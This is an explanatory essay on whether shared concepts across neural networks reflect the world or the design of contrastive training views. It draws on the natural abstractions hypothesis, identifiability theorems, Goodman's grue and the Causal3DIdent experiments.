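# Designer-Relative Abstractions and the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis

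## What are natural abstractions, and what are training views?

The natural abstractions hypothesis is that the physical world favours certain concepts, such as *tree* or *temperature*, so strongly that a wide variety of capable minds will converge on roughly the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want), set out the hypothesis in 2021 in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*.

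In self-supervised learning, engineers train a neural network on unlabelled data. One common method is to give the network two versions of the same input, such as two crops of one photograph, and train it to represent them alike. The engineers have to decide which versions count as the same. So when two networks end up with similar concepts, the cause may lie in the world or in that decision.

### The temperature of a gas

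A full description of the gas in a sealed box would list the position and velocity of every molecule, which takes six numbers for each of roughly 10²³ molecules. An engineer who wants to know how the gas will push on a piston can ignore nearly all of this and usually needs only the temperature, pressure and volume.

Wentworth attributes the loss of so much information to chaos. Any small uncertainty about the molecules' positions grows with each collision, so knowing their detailed arrangement now soon stops helping you predict their later arrangement. Only quantities that the dynamics conserve, such as the total energy and the number of molecules, remain useful for prediction. Something similar holds across space. Near equilibrium, a thermometer in one corner of the box also gives you the temperature in the opposite corner. Once you know that temperature, knowing how individual molecules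 move in the first corner doesn't help you predict anything more about the second.

Temperature here is a latent, a variable that nobody observes directly and that a model uses to explain or summarise its observations. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses temperature as its standard example of a natural latent. Roughly, a natural latent accounts for everything the parts of a system have in common, and one can work it out from any single part.

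Wentworth's 2021 post divides the hypothesis into three claims. Abstractability says that for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary with many fewer variables than the system itself. Convergence says that many different kinds of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. Human-compatibility says that people already use these summaries in everyday thought and language. For the gas, abstractability means that a few numbers are enough. Convergence means that a neural network trained on gases, or an alien physicist, would learn those numbers too. Human-compatibility means that they are the ones our thermometers and gauges measure. Wentworth regards abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and convergence as closer to mathematics, where the aim is to prove theorems about which systems learn which abstractions.

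Abstractability is the easiest of the three to believe. Wentworth's example is a sled on a slope. Billions of things could in principle affect its speed, but controlling perhaps a dozen makes the speed repeatable. But there may be more than one good summary. In the comments on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Maxwell distinguished a "useful" abstraction hypothesis, on which good summaries exist, from a "unique" one, on which there is a single natural summary for everyone, and accepted only the first. Maxwell pointed out that different cultures and academic fields divide things up differently even though human brains are nearly identical. Wentworth replied that the natural abstractions form an approximately discrete set. On this view, people who have never encountered snow will lack the concept, but no two people will have notions of snow that are arbitrarily close and yet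 different.

Convergence concerns internal structure. Wentworth accepts that two systems could make identical predictions while using quite different internal variables, and that would count as a failure of convergence. The range of minds that convergence covers is still unsettled. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Daniel Filan asked what class of agents Wentworth had in mind, and Wentworth replied that the mathematics did not yet address the question.

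Wentworth often argues for human-compatibility from how babies learn words. A one-megabyte image has about 8 million bits, so there are 2^8,000,000 possible images, and a learner that considered every possible way of sorting them into "apple" and "not apple" would need about that many labelled examples to find the right one. Babies need one or two, so they must start with a short list of things a word could plausibly mean. That seems right to me whatever theory of concepts one holds, but it doesn't show where the list comes from, since babies share a kind of brain as well as a world.

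Alignment researchers care about natural abstractions because human values concern trees, cars and other people, and hardly ever quantum fields. If AI systems reliably form the same concepts as humans, researchers can hope to find those concepts inside a network and use them to specify goals. Otherwise, they first have to work out how to translate between human concepts and the AI's.

### One training step on a photograph

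*A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a training recipe called SimCLR. Given a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the program draws two random transformations from a fixed set that includes cropping and resizing, colour distortion, and blurring. This produces two pictures, perhaps one of the dog's head with a purple cast and one of a blurred, greyish patch of flank and grass.

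Each of these is a view, one of two or more versions of an input that training treats as showing the same thing. An augmentation is a transformation that makes a new view from an existing input. A positive pair is two views that the learner has to represent similarly, and the view design is the rule engineers use to make or collect such pairs.

The encoder, here a standard image network, then turns each view into a list of 2,048 numbers. A small second network compresses that list into 128 numbers. Training compares these shorter codes and adjusts both networks so that the two codes from the dog photograph move closer together. After training, the engineers discard the second network and keep the encoder.

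On its own this would achieve nothing, because a model could trivially succeed by giving every picture the same code, which researchers call collapse. SimCLR prevents collapse by pushing each code away from the codes of other photographs in the same batch, known as negatives. A batch of 4,096 photographs has 8,192 views, so each view has one partner and 8,190 negatives.

A single formula, the InfoNCE loss, combines the pull and the push. It remains a standard choice; *When Softmax Fails at the Top* (2026) describes it as widely used. In a form close to the one given there, training tries to make the following number small:

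$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{+})/\tau) + \sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z, z^{-}_{j})/\tau)}\right]$$

Here $z$ is the code of one view, $z^{+}$ is the code of its partner, and $z^{-}_{1}, \dots, z^{-}_{K}$ are the codes of the $K$ negatives. The function $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two codes point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The constant $\tau$ is called the temperature, but it is unrelated to the temperature of the gas. A smaller $\tau$ magnifies differences in similarity. $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over views and their negatives.

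The fraction is the probability of picking the true partner from $K+1$ candidates. If the encoder has collapsed, all similarities equal 1, the fraction is 1/8,191, and the loss is about 9.01, the same as for blind guessing. If instead partners match perfectly, negatives are at right angles, and $\tau$ is 0.1, the fraction rises to about 0.73 and the loss falls to about 0.32.

The name InfoNCE comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, who also worked out what the ideal solution looks like. If the scoring function is flexible enough, the best score for a candidate $x^{+}$, given a view $x$, is proportional to

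$$\frac{p(x^{+}\mid x)}{p(x^{+})},$$

which measures how much likelier the candidate is as the partner of this particular view than as a random draw. They showed too that lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two views, that is, on how much one reveals about the other. Both quantities depend on how the pairs come about. An engineer who changes the menu of augmentations changes the target of training without touching a single photograph.

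Barlow Twins prevents collapse without negatives, by penalising codes whose components duplicate one another. Some self-supervised learning doesn't use pairs in this way. Language models, for example, mostly learn by predicting missing or upcoming words, which is practical because a vocabulary is finite. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, note that this kind of prediction carries over poorly to images, and that the joint training of two views developed partly as a substitute.

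### Content, style and identifiability

To study what such training recovers, the same authors suppose that an image $x$ arises from a list of latents $z$ through some function $f$, so that $x = f(z)$. They assume the latents fall into two blocks, $z = (c, s)$, where the content $c$ always stays the same across a positive pair and the style $s$ may change.

Content must stay the same in every pair, so a latent that changes in only some of them counts as style, regardless of its importance or meaning. If the augmentations distort colour, for example, the colour of the dog's coat is style, even if it matters to a breeder.

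A latent is identifiable if training with unlimited data and perfect optimisation can recover it, up to a stated ambiguity such as an invertible relabelling. Relabelling is harmless in the gas example, because a network that has learned temperature in Fahrenheit rather than Celsius has still learned temperature. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, under conditions they state, training on augmented pairs identifies the content block in this sense.

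### What unlabelled data leave open

Mathematicians have proved that, for general nonlinear models, a learner without pairs would not find the true latents, however capable it is and however many raw photographs it has.

This problem arises even in linear models, where each observation is a weighted sum of latents. If the latents are independent and follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, rotating them produces new combinations that fit the data equally well. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, describe the classical solution, which is to assume that the latents are not Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA), a method for separating mixed signals, is based on this assumption.

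This solution fails once the mixing can be nonlinear. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that for any two random variables $x_1$ and $x_2$ one can construct a function $g(x_1, x_2)$ that is independent of $x_1$. For example, we can keep each person's height and replace their weight with its percentile among people of exactly that height. The percentile is spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so it is independent of height, and the two numbers together are enough to reconstruct the original data. But we could equally keep weight and replace height with its percentile among people of the same weight. Both descriptions consist of independent factors and fit the data perfectly. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could be considered one of the underlying components.

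Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this into a result about disentanglement in modern representation learning. Disentanglement is the hope that each number in a learned code will track one factor of the world, such as an object's position or size. If there are at least two latents and they are independent, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$, then infinitely many invertible functions $f$ give $f(z)$ exactly the same distribution as $z$ while making each component of $f(z)$ depend on every component of $z$ almost everywhere.

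With two standard Gaussian latents, the trick is a 45-degree rotation, which replaces $z_1$ and $z_2$ by $(z_1+z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(z_1-z_2)/\sqrt{2}$. For other distributions, one can stretch each latent into a Gaussian, rotate, and undo the stretching. Either way, the model with the original latents and the model with the scrambled ones generate the same images with the same frequencies, so a learner that sees only the images cannot tell which model is right.

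The paper also reports an experiment with more than 12,000 models, trained using six methods on seven data sets. Random seeds and tuning settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the good models without access to the true factors. Because the data sets were small image collections with known factors and all the models were variational autoencoders, the experiment is weaker evidence about today's large networks than the theorem is about learning in principle.

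The theorem covers only independent latents, though Locatello and colleagues expect it to extend further. It also concerns arbitrary models, and they say explicitly that the real world may have structure a learner can exploit. Someone who believes in natural abstractions can say that this is their point, since the world is not an arbitrary model. Wentworth and Lorell start from the same difficulty, which they credit to the philosopher W. V. Quine: two models can make identical predictions with radically different internal structures. The theorem does rule out identifying the latents without an assumption that favours them over scrambled versions that fit the data equally well. That assumption has to be true of the data as well as built into the learner.

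Researchers have found several assumptions that work. Some restrict the function that turns latents into observations. Others require an extra variable, such as a time stamp, given which the latents are independent, or a second view of the same data. A video with sound already contains a second view, but for a still photograph someone has to create one by augmenting the image. Von Kügelgen and colleagues observe that the augmentations, and the odds of applying each, are "typically designed using human intelligence and domain knowledge", and that this is arguably a weak form of supervision.

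## What exactly is the argument that shared concepts reflect shared design?

If augmentations are a weak form of supervision, then networks trained with the same augmentations share that supervision, and it is unsurprising that they form similar concepts. Various people endorse parts of this argument, but nobody seems to have published all of it in one place, so the following version is a reconstruction.

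1. A network trained on positive pairs keeps what the two views of each pair share and drops what varies between them.
2. Whoever makes the pairs decides what they share.
3. The models that researchers have found to agree learned from pairs made in similar ways.
4. So the shared design explains the agreement, and the agreement tells us little about whether the world favours the concepts in question.

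Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved a version of step 1 for ideal training, under assumptions about how latent variables produce images. Only experiments can settle how closely real networks match this ideal.

Step 2 is nearly true by definition. Content is whatever stays the same across every pair, so anyone who determines the pairs also determines the content. Whether people determine the pairs is an empirical question. They do when they augment a still photograph, but when a camera films a barking dog, no engineer chooses what the picture and the sound have in common.

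Step 3 is also empirical, and it is the vaguest of the four. Checking it requires judging how similar the training recipes are across the models that agree. Many of those models, including most language models, were never trained on positive pairs, so the step must also cover similar text and similar training objectives to include them.

Step 4 is philosophical, since it concerns what counts as an explanation and as evidence. To follow from the other three steps, it also needs the premise that the models would have agreed about as often if the world had not favoured the concept.

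### Selecting features, inventing them, and knowing which

People who find the argument convincing can draw quite different conclusions from it. Suppose one team of engineers trains a network on pairs of simulated gas boxes that share only their temperature, and another team uses pairs that share only their volume. The first network learns temperature and the second learns volume. Both quantities are real, and both help predict how the gas will push on a piston. The mildest conclusion is that designers select among real features of the world, as these teams did.

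A designer-relative abstraction is a concept that a model holds because of how its designers made the training pairs, and that it would lack under another design. Temperature is such a concept in the temperature team's network, but it is also the standard example of a natural latent. So showing that a concept is designer-relative in some model doesn't show that it is unnatural.

A stronger conclusion is that designers can create features that correspond to nothing in the world. A coin-toss team, for example, could sort its boxes into two piles at random and pair boxes from the same pile. A large enough network can memorise which box is in which pile. Pile membership then stays the same across every positive pair, as temperature did for the temperature team, but it doesn't help predict how any gas behaves.

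If every model that agrees on temperature learned from pairs like the temperature team's, we can't infer from their agreement whether networks trained in other ways would find temperature too. This removes some support for the natural abstractions hypothesis but isn't evidence against it. Someone can accept the argument and still believe the hypothesis for other reasons, such as the physics of gases.

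### A test with invented numbers

The claim about evidence is easiest to check with a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true with how probable it is if the hypothesis is false. Let $F$ be the hypothesis that the world favours a certain concept, in the sense that most workable designs would lead to it. Let $A$ be the observation that two models both have the concept. Bayes' rule gives

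$$\frac{P(F\mid A)}{P(\neg F\mid A)} = \frac{P(A\mid F)}{P(A\mid \neg F)} \times \frac{P(F)}{P(\neg F)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it is close to 1, the observation barely changes anyone's opinion. The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration, and the last column assumes a starting probability of 50% for $F$.

| Observation | Probability if the world favours the concept | Probability if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | New probability of $F$ |
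|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models with one shared design agree | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 51% |
| Models with independent designs agree | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 89% |
| Models with one shared design disagree | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Models with independent designs disagree | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.22 | 18% |

Under one shared design, the pairs determine which concept the models will learn, so agreement is nearly certain whether or not the world favours that concept. Training more models in the same way adds little evidence, because whatever made the first two agree would make the next hundred agree. If the designs are independent, agreement would be quite a coincidence unless something outside the designs favoured the concept.

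The argument depends on the designs being independent. Two laboratories may write different augmentation code and still both want a network that recognises objects in photographs. In that case, the 0.10 might be 0.60 instead. If the 0.80 stays the same, the ratio drops from 8 to about 1.3, and the 50% rises only to 57%.

The result also depends on which alternative is assumed. Suppose two networks have memorised the coin-toss team's piles and are then shown new boxes. There is no rule to extend to the new boxes, so the networks are unlikely to sort them alike. Agreement on new inputs is therefore decent evidence that a concept marks something real, even under a single design, but poor evidence that the world favours that concept over other real ones, such as temperature over volume. The 0.90 in the table assumes the alternative that the concept is real but is only one of many that a design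 could have picked out.

### Consistent models and correct models

Some theory supports the idea that models trained alike will agree almost regardless of what the world is like. In *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) separate two properties that earlier work had mostly treated as one. Statistical identifiability means that training gives the same representation every time, up to a simple transformation such as a rotation. Structural identifiability means that the representation matches a latent variable in the process that generated the data.

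To state the definitions, let $\mathcal{S}$ be the set of parameter settings that make the average loss as small as possible, and let $f_\theta$ be the encoder with parameters $\theta$. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of transformations one is willing to ignore, and $\epsilon$ the error one is willing to tolerate. Training is statistically identifiable if

$$\text{for all } \theta, \theta' \in \mathcal{S} \text{ there is an } h \in \mathcal{H} \text{ with } \lVert f_\theta - h \circ f_{\theta'} \rVert \le \epsilon,$$

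and structurally identifiable if

$$\text{for all } \theta \in \mathcal{S} \text{ there is an } h \in \mathcal{H} \text{ with } \lVert h \circ f_\theta - u \rVert \le \epsilon,$$

where $u$ gives the true latent behind each input. The statistical condition compares trained models only with one another. The structural condition compares each of them with $u$.

If a factory's bathroom scales all respond partly to the user's height, any two of them will give consistent readings for everyone. Those readings are still not correct, because no relabelling of the dial can turn them into weights. Correctness does imply consistency, because if every trained model is close to the truth, the models are also close to one another, within a margin set by the tolerance.

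Nelson and colleagues prove statistical near-identifiability for the inner layers of a broad class of models, including next-word predictors and autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. They assume that the model's final outputs are identifiable and that its later layers don't stretch or squash distances too much. These assumptions are mostly about the model. To prove structural identifiability, they must also make assumptions about the world, namely that the true latents are independent and non-Gaussian and that the process turning latents into data roughly preserves distances. The model must also reconstruct its inputs perfectly.

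For contrastive training with the InfoNCE loss, an earlier theorem by Zimmermann and colleagues guarantees the same representation up to rotations, reflections and shifts, as long as the augmentations vary the true latents evenly in all directions. Nobody can check that condition in practice without already knowing the true latents. An engineer who trains ten networks and finds that they agree has evidence that they are consistent, but needs another argument to show that they are correct.

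Both definitions hold the data and the loss fixed, so neither covers a change in augmentations, which changes the distribution of training pairs. Even structural identifiability doesn't guarantee agreement across designs. The temperature team's network recovers temperature and the volume team's recovers volume, so both networks are correct but have different concepts. The natural abstractions hypothesis requires different designs to lead to the same correct concepts.

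### Harwood's four conditions

The closest published relative of the whole argument is Alfred Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* (2024), which is about minds in general and doesn't discuss positive pairs. Harwood's thesis is that when different minds end up with matching concepts, the cause is "almost entirely" that the minds are alike, and not that the world lends itself to those concepts. The post asks when two systems with different abstractions would refute the natural abstractions hypothesis. In case after case, Harwood finds, a defender could blame the disagreement on some difference between the systems or their surroundings. This yields four conditions for agreement:

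- **Similar observational apparatus.** A system that sees through a black-and-white camera won't form the concept *blue*.
- **Similar environments.** Someone who has never come across a laptop computer has no concept of one.
- **Similar selection pressures and physical constraints.** A tarantula could sit through lectures on Bulgarian history and still lack the concept *Bulgaria*.
- **Similar utility functions**, meaning similar goals. Honeybees have a concept for the dance that announces flowers 40 metres away. Humans worked out what the dances mean only after years of study, and only because some of them wanted to understand bees.

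Harwood illustrates the conditions about constraints and goals with an imaginary game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels. The player sees the whole grid, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps the player gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Then the grid resets to a random pattern.

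A program with plenty of memory could play perfectly using a list of 72 rules, two for each pixel, without any concept of halves. If training heavily penalised long programs, the result might have four rules that use the concepts *top half* and *bottom half*. Both programs have the same environment and goal, but only the shorter one uses the abstraction.

A second player has the same view of the grid and the same pressure to be brief, but scores points for white pixels on the outer rim and black pixels in the inner 4-by-4 square. Harwood expects this player to form the concepts *rim* and *middle* and to have no use for *top half*. Which half a pixel is in is unrelated to whether it is on the rim, because 8 of the 18 pixels in each half belong to the inner square. The scoring rule plays the same role as view design in contrastive training, because it determines which pixels the player can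 treat as the same without losing points.

The outcome of this thought experiment is easy to believe, but it counts less against natural abstractions than it seems to. If a random pattern means that each pixel gets its colour independently, then no pixel gives information about any other, and the grid has no structure for a concept to summarise. The players' concepts therefore come entirely from their goals. In Wentworth's gas, by contrast, a thermometer in one corner gives information about the opposite corner. A fairer test would use a grid with regularities of its own, perhaps one where every column starts out in a single colour and the players can see only part of the board. If players with different goals all formed the concept *column*, that would support Wentworth's view.

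The other examples also don't support "almost entirely". A system needs a colour camera to form the concept *blue*, but it won't form the concept if the camera is pointed at a grey wall. The camera and the coloured world are both necessary, and the examples don't show that one contributes much more than the other.

Harwood's sharpest complaint is that the hypothesis, with all four conditions attached, comes close to what the post calls the Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis, the claim that a wide variety of systems will converge provided that they "are exactly the same in every respect". That is a fair complaint against anyone who adds a condition for each new counterexample. But Wentworth doesn't accept all four conditions. In the comments, he requires a mostly shared environment and argues that sufficiently general capabilities can overcome the other differences.

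The conditions also come in degrees, and Harwood discusses a proposal by Alex Altair that uses this fact. A small change in a system's goals might change its abstractions only a little, and a large change in abstractions might require exponentially different goals. Harwood had found no work that developed the idea. For view design, it would mean asking how far engineers have to distort a training recipe before a given concept disappears. It would be fair to call a concept natural if only the most contrived recipes removed it.

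Harwood also leaves open the possibility that the world has an objective set of abstractions that many minds never adopt. Even if general relativity is the correct account of gravity, an agent whose goals need only Newtonian mechanics may never learn it. This possibility fits the milder conclusion that designers select among real features. To show that minds converge on the objective abstractions, one would also have to prove that those abstractions are the most useful.

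### Grue, ducklings and natural kinds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" to illustrate an earlier version of this problem. For some future time $t$, a thing is grue if someone examines it before $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. Yet we expect an emerald first examined after $t$ to be green, although it would have to be blue to be grue.

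Past experience fits both patterns equally well, so it gives no reason to prefer green. Goodman wrote in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1983, based on lectures from 1953), "Regularities are where you find them, and you can find them anywhere." His own answer was that valid predictions depend on how people have actually described and anticipated the world in words. This is close to step 2, but with a community of speakers instead of a team of engineers.

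Goodman's *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) criticizes the notion of similarity itself, arguing that we can't measure how alike two things are by counting the properties they share. If the universe contains only two swans and a duckling, and membership of any class counts as a property, the two swans share exactly two properties, because they both belong to the class of swans and the class of all three birds. The first swan and the duckling also share two, because they both belong to the class containing just them and the class of all three. In a universe of $n$ things, any two share exactly $2^{n-2}$ properties, because each of the other $n-2$ things can be either in or out of a class that contains both.

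Satosi Watanabe proved a corresponding result about predicates and named it the theorem of the ugly duckling. In *Epistemological Relativity*, Watanabe (1986) treats the duckling and grue as examples of a single "logico-linguistic" kind of relativity. Blumson, in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?*, shows that the theorem makes all resemblances equal only with two further premises. The first is that every possible predicate corresponds to a property, and the second is that degree of resemblance depends only on how many properties two things share and how many they don't. Blumson would give up the second premise and weight properties by how natural or important they are.

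Goodman considered weighting by importance and thought it too unstable, because importance changes with context and interest. At an airport check-in, a spectator may notice the shape and colour of the bags, while the pilot cares about their weight and the passengers care about who owns them and where they are going. Each would sort the bags differently, so if each made positive pairs to train a network, the three networks would differ. Step 3 has the same weakness, since whether two laboratories make their pairs "in similar ways" depends on which features of a training recipe one counts as important.

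Like Locatello and colleagues' theorem about scrambled latents, these arguments prove that a preference for some properties over others must have a source, but not that the source must be a person. The pilot attends to weight because of the job, but heavy bags burden an aircraft regardless of who is observing it.

Quine replies along these lines in "Natural Kinds" (1969). In a passage that *Evolution Quotes* (2012) reproduces, he calls our sense of comparative similarity an animal endowment. He suggests that it is presumably a product of natural selection to the extent that it fits the regularities of nature. An animal that grouped poisonous berries with edible ones would leave fewer descendants than one that told them apart. Quine adds that our standards of similarity keep changing as we grow up and learn science, moving from an immediate, subjective sense of likeness towards one based on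 scientific hypotheses.

If Quine is right, step 4 needs amending. Evolution and science have shaped the engineers' sense of which changes to a photograph matter, so their augmentations already carry some information about the world. Both the design and the world can then explain why the models agree. But because that information is in the design, once we know which pairs the engineers used, their models' agreement adds very little evidence about the world, for the same reason that the likelihood ratio under a shared design was close to 1.

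Quine's reply doesn't establish a single standard of similarity for all minds either. Natural selection favours the distinctions that matter to a particular way of life, and honeybees and humans have ended up with different ones. Engineers also don't simply copy the standard they inherited. Colour is among the first things people notice when they compare two objects, but SimCLR's designers chose to distort it in the training images.

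## Does the choice of views decide what a model learns?

If distorting the colours of training images is enough to keep a network from learning colour, then SimCLR's designers decided part of what their network would learn when they chose their augmentations. The first two steps of the argument generalise this. The first is that training on positive pairs keeps what the views share and drops what varies between them. The second is that whoever makes the pairs decides what is shared and what varies. The best evidence for both steps comes from von Kügelgen and colleagues. Their theorem about ideal training supports the argument almost completely, but their experiments on a real network support it only in part.

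### The content and style theorem

In their model, an image is $x = f(z)$ with latents $z = (c, s)$, and an augmentation redraws the same scene with some of its settings changed. The second view is $\tilde{x} = f(c, \tilde{s})$, where

$$p(\tilde{z}\mid z) = \delta(\tilde{c} - c)\, p(\tilde{s}\mid s).$$

The symbol $\delta$ means that the content is copied exactly. The new style is random and may depend on the old one. The latents may also depend on one another, which most earlier results did not allow. For example, species can be content and fur colour can be style, even if most hares are brown.

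An encoder $g$ *block-identifies* the content $c$ if $g(x) = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. The code $g(x)$ then contains all the information in the content, and it contains information about style only where content and style are correlated.

The theorem is about encoders that turn an image into $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, where $n_c$ is the number of content latents. Training minimises

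$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde{x})\rVert^2\right] - H(g(x)).$$

The first term, called alignment, is the average squared distance between the two codes of a positive pair. $H$ is the entropy of the codes, which grows as they spread out more evenly, so subtracting it penalises collapse. As the number of negatives increases, the InfoNCE loss behaves more and more like this combination of pull and push. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that any smooth encoder with the lowest possible loss block-identifies the content, provided that:

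- $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so each image corresponds to exactly one setting of the latents;
- the latents are continuous, with a smooth density that is positive almost everywhere;
- each style latent has some chance of changing, and when it changes it can take any value close to the old one.

### How the proof works

The proof starts by finding the lowest possible loss. Alignment is never negative, and the entropy of codes confined to a unit cube is never positive, reaching zero only when the codes fill the cube evenly. So no encoder has a loss below zero.

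One encoder achieves zero loss. It inverts $f$ to recover the content, replaces the first content latent by its percentile, replaces the second by its percentile among cases with the same first latent, and so on. The same method earlier turned weight into a number independent of height. The codes fill the cube evenly, and both views of a pair get the same code. Since zero loss is attainable, every encoder that minimises the loss must align all pairs perfectly and fill the cube evenly.

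The output of such an encoder depends on content alone. If it also depended on a style latent, say the colour of the dog's coat, then at some point a small change in coat colour would change the code, and because everything is smooth, the same would be true nearby. The augmentation has a positive probability of producing two views whose coat colours lie on either side of that point. Their codes would differ, which contradicts perfect alignment.

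The rest of the proof uses the entropy term to show that the encoder doesn't lose any content. With a single content latent, if the code rose and then fell as the latent increased, codes would pile up around the turning point instead of spreading evenly, as the entropy term requires. For several latents, the proof uses a result by Zimmermann and colleagues that a smooth map between two well-behaved densities of this kind must be invertible.

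The only fact about the pairs that the proof uses is which latents are always the same in both views. The paper states that "the choice of augmentation implicitly determines the content-style partition", and it advises particular care in safety-critical fields such as medical imaging.

This supports the milder reading of the argument, that designers select features but don't invent them. Content is assumed to be part of what generated the image, and the encoder has to be smooth. The coin-toss team's random piles fail the smoothness requirement, because two nearly identical boxes can land in different piles.

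A simulation with five content and five style latents agreed with the theorem. $R^2$ measured how well the codes predicted each latent, from about 0 for no predictive value to 1 for perfect prediction. Content scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in all four versions of the simulation. Style scored 0.07 when it was independent of content, but 0.80 when content influenced it. Designers therefore can't easily remove a feature that is correlated with content. For example, if most hares are brown, a network that recognises hares can guess their colour well, even if its training pairs scrambled colour.

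### How the content divides into concepts

Suppose the content is an object's horizontal and vertical position. By the theorem's standard, a code that contains their sum and difference is just as good as one that contains the positions themselves, because one can calculate the positions from it. But it has no single number for horizontal position. The natural abstractions hypothesis is about internal structure, so a defender should care which of these codes a model learns.

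Pairs can settle this too, if engineers design them for the purpose. Smith (2026), in *Variance Fingerprints*, lets both positions jitter between views of an image and records how strong the jitter was for each image. If the two jitters are independent with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$, the sum and the difference, each divided by $\sqrt{2}$, have covariance

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2).$$

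When the variances are equal, the sum and difference are uncorrelated, just like the original positions, so there is no basis for choosing one description over the other. To fix this, Smith makes the variances respond differently to the recorded strength $s$, for instance as $e^{s}$ and $e^{2s}$. The sum and difference are then correlated whenever $s$ isn't zero, and only the original positions stay independent in every image. Smith proves, for a Gaussian model, that distinct responses of this kind identify each factor separately. The method recovered the factors almost perfectly in simulations. It also improved their separation in simple images, but Smith had to know the factors beforehand to build suitable augmentations for those tests.

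Nelson and colleagues recover individual factors without designing any pairs, by running independent component analysis on the codes of a trained autoencoder. On synthetic benchmarks, this separated the factors about as well as the best existing methods. So the divisions between concepts can come from the augmentation protocol, as in Smith's method, or from statistical regularities in the data, such as the independence that this analysis relies on.

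### What survives in rendered scenes

Von Kügelgen and colleagues built a data set called Causal3DIdent to see what ordinary augmentations do. Each picture shows one of seven objects, such as a teapot or a hare, above a coloured ground and under a coloured spotlight. The scenes are computer-rendered, so the researchers know the value of every latent variable. Some of these variables depend on others. For example, hares tend to match the colours around them.

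They trained a ResNet18, a standard convolutional image network, with the InfoNCE loss and a code of eight numbers, then tried to predict each latent from the code. The table gives averages over three random seeds. The scores are $R^2$ except for class, which is scored by accuracy. Guessing among the seven equally common objects would score about 0.14.

| Views made by | Class | Object position | Object rotation | Object hue | Background hue | Spotlight position |
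|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Large crops and colour distortion | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.93 |

With the same scenes, architecture and loss, the score for background hue goes from 0.01 under colour distortion to 1.00 under crops. This is a clear case of view design deciding whether a network learns something. Neither augmentation is enough by itself for the network to learn class, but together they bring its score to 0.97 or higher. Replacing SimCLR with Barlow Twins gave mostly similar results, and the same trend appeared, with some caveats, in more than a million real images of objects moved by a robotic arm.

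### Shortcuts

According to the theorem, the network should have learned the object's class in every row, because a teapot is still a teapot after cropping or recolouring. But of the properties the researchers measured, the network learned only the background colour when trained with small crops alone. The researchers attribute such failures to shortcuts, easy features that let a network do well in training without learning the ones its designers care about.

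Background colour is a good shortcut for matching a view to its partner. Knowing the class narrows the candidates to about one in seven, while detecting the background colour precisely can rule out almost all the wrong ones. Once the network can detect that colour well, it gains little by learning anything more. Colour distortion removes this shortcut, so the network has to use other features.

Editing pixels can also produce images that the renderer never would. In Causal3DIdent, each coloured element varies only in hue, but colour distortion varies colour in about three dimensions. Anything that stays constant under this new variation becomes extra content, and the network may encode it instead of class.

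To check this, the researchers changed the latents directly and chose views to match, so that the pairs fitted their model. The score for class was then 1.00 every time. This suggests that the problem is mainly the mismatch between real augmentations and those the theorem assumes. It also means that the theorem is a weaker guide for photographs, where augmentations edit pixels.

Even these cleaner pairs didn't preserve all the content. When only hues changed, the object's position along one axis should have survived, but it scored 0.15 in the final code. The paper calls this inexplicable. The same position scored 0.88 in the layer just before, so the network had extracted it and then discarded it.

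The paper's reading of the combined augmentations also seems too simple. According to the paper, crops turn position and rotation into style and colour distortion does the same to hue, leaving class as the only content. But in the rows for combined augmentations, position still scores at least 0.59 and rotation at least 0.56. Class alone can't account for these scores. When the researchers varied rotation directly, so that only its link with class remained, it scored 0.28. Spotlight position, which has no connection with class, reached 0.93.

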